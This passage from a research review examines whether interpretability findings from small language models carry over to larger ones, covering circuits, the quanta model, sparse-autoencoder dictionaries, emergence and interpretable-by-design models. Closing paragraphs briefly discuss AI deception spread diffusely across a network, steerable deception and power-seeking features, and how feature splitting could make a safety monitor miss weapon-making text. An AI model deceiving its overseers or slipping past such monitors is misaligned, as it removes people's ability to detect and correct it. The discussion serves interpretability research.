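The contrast between families could have other causes. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention. For factual recall, the two families also received differently worded questions. The counts may not be equivalent, because six or seven heads share each set of values in these Qwen models. If a removal disables the shared values, as the paper's explanation implies, one removal in Qwen affects as many heads as six or seven removals in Pythia. That could explain much of the gap in induction, but not the gap in factual recall.

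The strongest evidence against circuits reappearing in larger models comes from the Qwen family. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the most important head for factual recall was in layer 4, and removing the first layer of attention reduced accuracy by 36%. In the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the most important head was in the first layer, and removing that layer of attention reduced accuracy by 97% and 93%, respectively. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition. Someone who used the smallest model to locate factual recall in the next larger one would therefore look in the wrong layer.

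Three model sizes, however, are too few to distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Venkatesh also gives inconsistent figures for the smallest model, with one removal in the results table and eight in the text.

Circuits are hard to identify in the first layer because its heads seem to process the input for every task. Xu found that removing five random heads from the first layer in OLMo lowered performance by an average of 58 points on a task about continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Venkatesh removed heads from other layers as a control but reports no comparison with random heads in the first layer. The bottleneck also appeared in the first layer for IOI in the same two models, so it may be part of how these models process text for any task, including factual recall.

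### More than one mechanism for the same task

These comparisons assume that a model performs a task in only one way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested that assumption in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The first experiment deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and recalling which object was in which box. A circuit found on addition did not work at all for boxes, and a circuit found on boxes reproduced only 12% of the full model's performance on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture reproduced 92% of performance on addition and 70% on boxes, as good as or better than the single-task circuits. Nearly all of its connections were also in at least one of the single-task circuits. A circuit can therefore pass the usual test of reproducing the full model's performance while combining two unrelated mechanisms.

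Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 variants of four familiar tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, some IOI sentences had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on the first object but only 27% on the eighth.

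Transfer in only one direction does not necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ, because a harder variant may use everything the easier one does and more. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, and four of them involved IOI. These failures occurred in all three models.

Comparing a small model with a large one could give different results for different versions of the same task. Tigges and colleagues used 70 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences from one generator and found that Pythia models of different sizes handle them similarly. The larger models may still have additional mechanisms for sentences that the smaller ones get wrong.

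Wording may also explain why GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers first mapped the IOI circuit, did poorly on Xu's prompts. Its top prediction was correct only 13% of the time, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time. Rai and colleagues limited each model to tasks it could do reasonably well, and they kept IOI for GPT-2 small. The low scores are therefore probably specific to Xu's prompts and do not show that a model of this size cannot do the task.

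### Counting the characters in a line

A more favourable case for carry-over is text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. To predict where each line ends, a model has to count the characters already on the line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. If lines hold 80 characters and the current one has 75, a seven-letter word has to go on the next line. This task is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives tokens of varying length and cannot see the page.

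Michaud and colleagues grouped the predictions of the 70-million-weight Pythia model to look for quanta, and one group consisted of line breaks of this kind. Two years later, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger commercial model from Anthropic.

They found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in its internal state. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain fire when the animal is in particular locations. The model counts characters by adding the lengths of successive tokens. Attention heads then "twist" the curve so that the model can estimate how much room is left on the line.

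The skill clearly exists at both ends of this range of sizes, which suggests that some of what large models do is already present in very small ones, where it might be easier to study. But Michaud and colleagues identified a group of similar predictions without mapping the mechanism behind them, so the small model might count in another way. The research also went in the opposite direction from the one the argument recommends, because researchers first explained the mechanism in detail in the large model and others then looked for it in smaller ones.

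In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for this manifold in several open models, including Pythia 410M, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They found that how well a model places line breaks depends on its architecture and training data as well as its size.

Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, using four other tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Clear curves appeared when a model could work out the quantity from nearby tokens, but not when it had to combine information from many positions or infer the quantity from the text's meaning. The twisting was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3. Several model families thus seem to learn to count simple quantities along a curve, though they rely on this method to different degrees.

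### Shared data or shared order

A circuit might recur in models of different sizes because the models learn in the same order, with a small model covering only the early part of the sequence. It might also recur because the models train on similar data. Copying helps any model predict text in which names and phrases repeat, so models of every size might develop a copying mechanism regardless of what they learn before or after it.

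The Pythia results can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because models of all sizes trained on the same texts in the same order. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the quanta model, in which the order of learning depends on frequency, may explain why the circuits they studied formed at similar times. If so, the shared order would result from the shared data and would not be the reason circuits recur.

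The most direct evidence about data comes from an experiment that changed the text but kept the network the same. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences of several segments. Each sequence had a hidden variable, comparable to the topic of an article, that influenced a hidden variable for each segment, comparable to the topic of a paragraph. The last token of each segment depended on both variables, so a network could improve its predictions by combining clues from several segments.

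Some networks were trained on sequences with an overall topic, and others on sequences with similar surface statistics but no overall topic. Induction heads, function vectors and self-repair (in which some heads compensate for the removal of others) all developed much more strongly in the first group than in the second, where they stayed near zero.

Rohweder and colleagues also trained larger models on two artificial languages and compared them with OLMo 1B, which learned from natural text. In one language, each token depended only on the few tokens before it. The other had a grammar in which documents contained sentences and sentences contained subjects, verbs and objects. Induction heads appeared abruptly after about 6,000 steps in the model trained on the grammar, and they grew similarly to those in OLMo. The model trained on the simpler language never developed them.

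Two models may therefore share a mechanism without sharing any training text, since the tokens of the artificial grammar were abstract symbols with no relation to English. The data seem to need a common structure. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the effect to hierarchy, but in their grammar each document also had its own set of common words. Copying from earlier in a document would help a model predict those words even if the sentences had no nested structure, so repetition within documents might be enough to produce induction heads. Both explanations attribute the mechanism to the data, and neither refers to the size of circuits or the order in which they form.

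If circuits reappear in larger models because of the training data, they can do so even if networks don't learn small circuits before large ones. Suppose that networks learn the most frequent skills first, and that a very common skill needs 20 attention heads while a rare one needs 2. A small model might learn only the common skill, and a larger model would learn that skill first and then add the rare one.

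The same holds for a wide linear network trained with the simplified version of Muon. It finishes learning the weaker component first but later learns the stronger one, so the trained network still contains the solution of a network with one hidden neuron.

Training data only partly explains why circuits recur across models. The data determines which computations are useful to a model, but several mechanisms can often perform the same computation. OLMo and OLMoE, for example, learned from similar data but depended on different attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI). Learning circuits in the same order might help explain why two models sometimes develop the same mechanism, because a model builds new circuits partly from those it already has.

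Circuits found in small models may reappear in larger ones because the models learn in the same order or because they train on the same data. Researchers could test these explanations by training small and large models on identical text, with optimisers that produce different orders of learning. If the finished circuits still matched across sizes, shared data would be the better explanation. If they matched only when the order of learning did, researchers would need to know how a large model was trained before applying an explanation of a small model's circuits to it.

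## What larger models add that small ones cannot show

If the carry-over claim holds without exception, a large model contains every mechanism of a small one. The share of the large model that researchers would then understand depends on whether they count every mechanism equally or weight each one by how often the model uses it.

### A thousand mechanisms out of a million

In the quanta model, where a network learns discrete mechanisms in order of frequency, the avoidable loss falls as *n*^−α, where *n* is the number of mechanisms learned. In this example, α is 0.34, the exponent that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 for how the loss of language models falls with their number of weights. The small model has 1,000 mechanisms and the large one has a million, and the avoidable loss of a model with a single mechanism is set to 1.

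The small model's mechanisms have removed 0.904 of that loss, leaving 0.096, and the large model's have removed 0.991, leaving 0.009. The thousand mechanisms the two models share therefore account for about 91% of the large model's improvement, though they make up only 0.1% of its mechanisms.

The gap between those percentages exists because the large model rarely uses most of its mechanisms. The thousandth mechanism matters for about one prediction in 37,000, and the millionth for about one in 390 million. Together, the 999,000 mechanisms that the small model lacks matter for about 7% of predictions.

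An explanation is usually tested by how much of a model's performance it reproduces. By that test, an explanation of only the small model would seem to cover nine-tenths of the large one. The missing mechanisms would barely affect an average over ordinary text, even if some of them mattered a great deal. For example, a procedure for making a dangerous chemical could be very rare in the training data and still be the main reason for studying the model.

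The 91% depends heavily on α. Michaud and colleagues' figures for the Pythia models imply an α of 0.08, and at that value the shared thousand would account for only about 63% of the improvement.

The calculation also adopts the quanta model's assumptions that each prediction relies on one mechanism and that every mechanism reduces the loss by the same amount when used. The second assumption is doubtful, because a rare fact can make an otherwise unguessable word nearly certain. If each of the 999,000 rarer mechanisms reduced the loss three times as much per use as the common ones, the share of the first thousand would drop from 91% to about 78%. Finally, the calculation assumes that the small model has learned exactly the thousand most common mechanisms, but in the parity experiments the order of learning only roughly followed frequency.

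### Three accounts of what scaling does

Michaud's January 2026 essay distinguishes three accounts of what scaling does inside a model. Scaling might add ever rarer mechanisms, as in the calculation above. It might change everything, so that a large model does even common things in a new way. Or it might add mechanisms that are useful in many predictions but hard to learn. Which account is right matters to anyone who develops an interpretability tool on small models and hopes to use it on large ones.

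If scaling adds rarer mechanisms, the tool should still find the ones behind most predictions. It would miss the rare ones, but perhaps only because researchers had not run it on enough text of the right kind. The new mechanisms need not be harder to understand, so the remaining work would take a long time but resemble what researchers have already done.

If scaling changes everything, the tool would find little and could mislead, because it might still detect components that resemble the small model's in places where other components now do most of the computation. The shift of factual recall to the first layer in larger Qwen models is a possible example. The IOI algorithm stayed much the same across Pythia sizes, which is evidence against a complete change.

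If larger models add mechanisms that are hard but frequently needed, the tool would find all the familiar parts and miss something that affects a large share of the model's output. In the quanta calculation, a single hard mechanism needed for 5% of predictions would reduce the loss almost as much as all 999,000 rare ones combined. A researcher who understood every mechanism except this one could list nearly all of them and still explain the model's behavior poorly.

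The available evidence fits more than one account. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, for instance, only the larger OLMo models learned the invented tasks that were both rare and complex. Under the first account, small models should fail at these tasks because they are rare, and under the third because they are difficult, so the result doesn't favor either account. A common but difficult task would be more informative.

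The answer may also differ between stages of training. Ordinary text contains an almost endless supply of rare facts, and learning each one lowers the loss a little, so the first account seems plausible for pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing whole tasks, and it can exercise the same few skills, such as checking a step or recovering from an error, across thousands of different problems. It therefore seems more likely to produce mechanisms that are hard to learn and then used constantly. If so, a small pretrained model would be a worse guide to a large model trained by reinforcement learning than to a large model that was only pretrained.

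A related worry appears in the discussion under *The Plan − 2024 Update*, a forum post about a research programme on how networks represent the world. The post's author expects that findings about present networks might stay true of later ones but lose their relevance. The example is a move from a model that simply continues text to a much bigger reasoning model that in effect simulates a society of people talking. An explanation of how each token follows from the last could still hold perfectly, but the relation between those tokens and what the system does in the world would have changed.

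### What larger dictionaries find

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for rare mechanisms, or at least rare features. It learns a dictionary of features from which it reconstructs a model's internal states. The crosscoders that track features through training do this too, but a sparse autoencoder usually works on a single finished model. A penalty on the features' total activation keeps all but a few inactive at any one time.

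In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The dictionaries had room for about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together these reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the model's internal state.

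The larger dictionaries had features for rarer things. Commonly mentioned chemical elements almost always had their own feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The same was true of cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features.

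Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature, because features can combine. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

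This pattern resembles the first of Michaud's accounts, with a long tail of rare items that only a larger inventory includes. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link with Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. In the quanta formula, that would put α near zero, where rare items matter much more than at 0.34. However, all three dictionaries describe the same large model, so they show that it has a long tail of concepts but not which of these a smaller model would lack. It is also unclear whether the pattern reflects how often a concept appeared in Claude's training data or in the autoencoder's, since the two were trained on similar text.

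A single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest, which Templeton and colleagues call feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also contained a group of earthquake features that had no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest, so the small dictionary was not simply the most common part of the large one.

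Because features split, the number of features in a larger dictionary doesn't show how many new concepts it contains. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1 million working features in the smallest and 12 million in the largest. If every feature had split into eleven, as the San Francisco one did, splitting alone would explain nearly all of this growth. San Francisco is one hand-picked case, though, so splitting could account for far less.

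*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* is an attempt to separate the two kinds of growth. It found that larger dictionaries learn some features similar to those of smaller ones and others that are entirely new. Combining features from dictionaries of several sizes gave a better reconstruction than an ordinary dictionary with the same number of features. But the combined dictionary tended to have more features active at once, so the comparison is not quite fair.

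Splitting creates a practical problem for monitoring a model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* matched safety-related features from the smallest dictionary with counterparts in the largest. One feature was for descriptions of making weapons or drugs, and its counterpart was for descriptions of making drugs. A monitor that switched from the first feature to the second might no longer detect descriptions of making weapons.

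Some of the feature splitting may come from the dictionary rather than the model. Because the dictionary is trained with a penalty on activation, it can learn a single feature for a common combination, such as a red triangle, instead of one feature for red and another for triangles. It can also use many features to cover neighbouring stretches of a single curve, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

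Using neurons as the unit of analysis might avoid the problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's neurons give as sparse a description as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they use neurons to trace circuits. The model's design fixes the number of neurons, so researchers who use them don't have to choose how finely to divide the concepts. But a larger model still has more neurons, and there is no reason to expect each one to match a neuron in the smaller model.

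### Sudden abilities and new mechanisms

If scaling adds mechanisms, abilities might appear abruptly as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected many examples, including arithmetic on multi-digit numbers. Performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose quickly, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from small models.

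Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 70% to 80% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from about 3% to 11% to 35%. Scoring each token separately would show steady improvement instead of a jump.

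Later work found that scoring does not explain every sudden jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) reported that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that random seeds can also matter. On some tasks, each training run either produces the ability or fails to, and the probability of success changes smoothly with model size. Someone who trains only one model at each size may therefore see a jump at a size that depends partly on luck.

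None of this shows directly whether a new mechanism has appeared. A smooth curve can result from many sudden additions, as in the quanta model, and a sudden rise can follow slow growth, as in the parity networks. Schaeffer's argument removes one reason to believe that new mechanisms appear at scale, but it isn't evidence that none do.

Sawmya and colleagues checked which of their academic-subject features from the 12-billion-weight Pythia model were also active in smaller ones. Models with up to 160 million weights activated fewer than 5% of them. The next size up, with 410 million weights, activated about 95%, and the share hardly changed in larger models. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity to hold such concepts.

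That would be a striking case of new features appearing together, but the method makes it hard to accept as it stands. The internal states of models of different widths are not directly comparable, so Sawmya and colleagues first rotated each smaller model's states to fit those of the largest as closely as possible. The jump may partly reflect the model size at which this fit became good enough. Their dictionary was also very coarse, with only 512 features, one active at a time, and labels such as "Business and Economic Dynamics". A 410-million-weight model could respond to that broad theme while lacking much of the information about business in the 12-billion-weight model. Since every feature came from the largest model, the levelling off does not show that models beyond 410 million weights add little. A finer dictionary might have found many features that only those larger models have.

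### Whether larger models are harder to interpret

The additions might matter less if larger models were also easier to understand. A commenter under *The Plan − 2024 Update* said many interpretability researchers believe that more techniques work, and give clearer results, on bigger and more capable language models, presumably because their representations are more structured. Another commenter replied that this was not at all obvious and that they would "weakly bet" on the opposite, even ignoring the extra abilities there are to study in a larger model.

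A third commenter reconciled the two views by comparing models to cliffs. Climbing tools might grip better on large cliffs, but small cliffs could still be easier to climb because their routes are shorter and less technical. On this view, researchers who want tools for large models should test them on large models, even if they never finish analyzing one.

Someone else in the thread asked for a concrete technique that works better at scale, and *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) has since provided one. Language models break words in many non-Latin scripts into a large number of tokens, then reassemble the pieces internally. The method finds these reassembled words and adds them to the model's vocabulary as single tokens. In Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 9 billion weights, it generally shortened texts more in the larger models, though the 4-billion-weight model was an exception. The paper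 suggests that smaller models do worse because several languages share fewer weights and because there are fewer layers in which to find the reassembled word. The result is useful, but the tool only has to find one kind of representation, so its success does not show that anyone understands the larger models better.

Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how well people could interpret nine image models. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade older, and neither larger models nor larger data sets helped. In *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Neel Nanda says that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, which he considers completely unlike image models. The "valley" in the title is the idea that models are understandable when very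 simple, become confusing as they grow, and become clear again once their concepts resemble human ones. Large language models might be on either side of such a valley, or there might be no valley.

Another commenter on *The Plan − 2024 Update* proposed the opposite pattern, in which interpretability works best on models of intermediate capability. Models weaker than GPT-2 may be too primitive for human intuitions to apply. Very capable models bring practical difficulties, such as the need for larger dictionaries. A more basic difficulty is that wider models have room for vastly more features, which may also be finer-grained, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

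Part of this disagreement arises because the comparisons change size and capability together. One participant in the exchange suggested that the larger of two equally capable models would be easier to interpret because it would need less superposition, the packing of more features into an internal state than the state has dimensions. With the same amount to store, it could keep its features further apart.

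Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran a nearly controlled test of this idea on weight-sparse models, in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the predictions improved and the circuits shrank.

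At a comparable pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense one. The circuit for closing strings used nine connections. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation of the sparse model thus led to a correct prediction about dense ones, which is the kind of transfer that proponents of the carry-over argument hope for.

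*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this approach to single weights. Its automated method found explanations for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that strongly affected the sparse models' predictions, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

These results show that a larger model isn't necessarily harder to interpret, but the large models people use may still be hard to interpret because they are dense and their makers use the extra capacity to have them learn more. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are so inefficient that they will probably never match the abilities of the best dense ones. The tasks also stayed the same as the models grew. A wider model may have a simpler circuit for closing strings and still contain more circuits than anyone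 could read, since the team needed about a day for each circuit it examined by hand.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for a different design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, compiled a list of over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them. It then trained language models to pass their final internal state through a layer that represents those concepts. This makes the score for each possible next token an exact sum of contributions from known concepts and from a remainder.

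Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately and relied more on the known concepts and less on the remainder. The constraint made the models somewhat less accurate at predicting text, but this loss did not grow with scale. A version with 8 billion weights came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

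This is the most direct evidence that interpretability can improve with scale, though it concerns a particular kind of interpretability. A larger model is better at predicting most things, including labels it was trained on. The concept layer comes after the rest of the network, so it can show that a concept influenced an answer but not how the earlier layers computed that concept. The list of concepts was also fixed in advance, so anything else a larger model learns goes into the remainder, where one would expect to find the mechanisms that small models lack.

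*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow. This could happen even if every tool worked better on larger models, because the number of things to explain might rise faster than the tools improve.

Explaining models one mechanism at a time may also miss the behaviours that matter most for safety, whatever the model's size, because those behaviours may not have a mechanism of their own. A model might learn to deceive, for example, through a huge number of small changes spread over much of the network. Understanding a third of those changes might be of little use in predicting whether the model will deceive in a particular case.

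Some results from Claude 3 Sonnet count against the most pessimistic version of this. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, flattery and power-seeking, and turning individual features up or down changed the model's outputs accordingly. But a single feature can influence a behaviour without being responsible for it. Templeton and colleagues also warn that a model may represent the idea of lying, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. Finding a feature that is active whenever a text mentions lies does not show which of these is the case.
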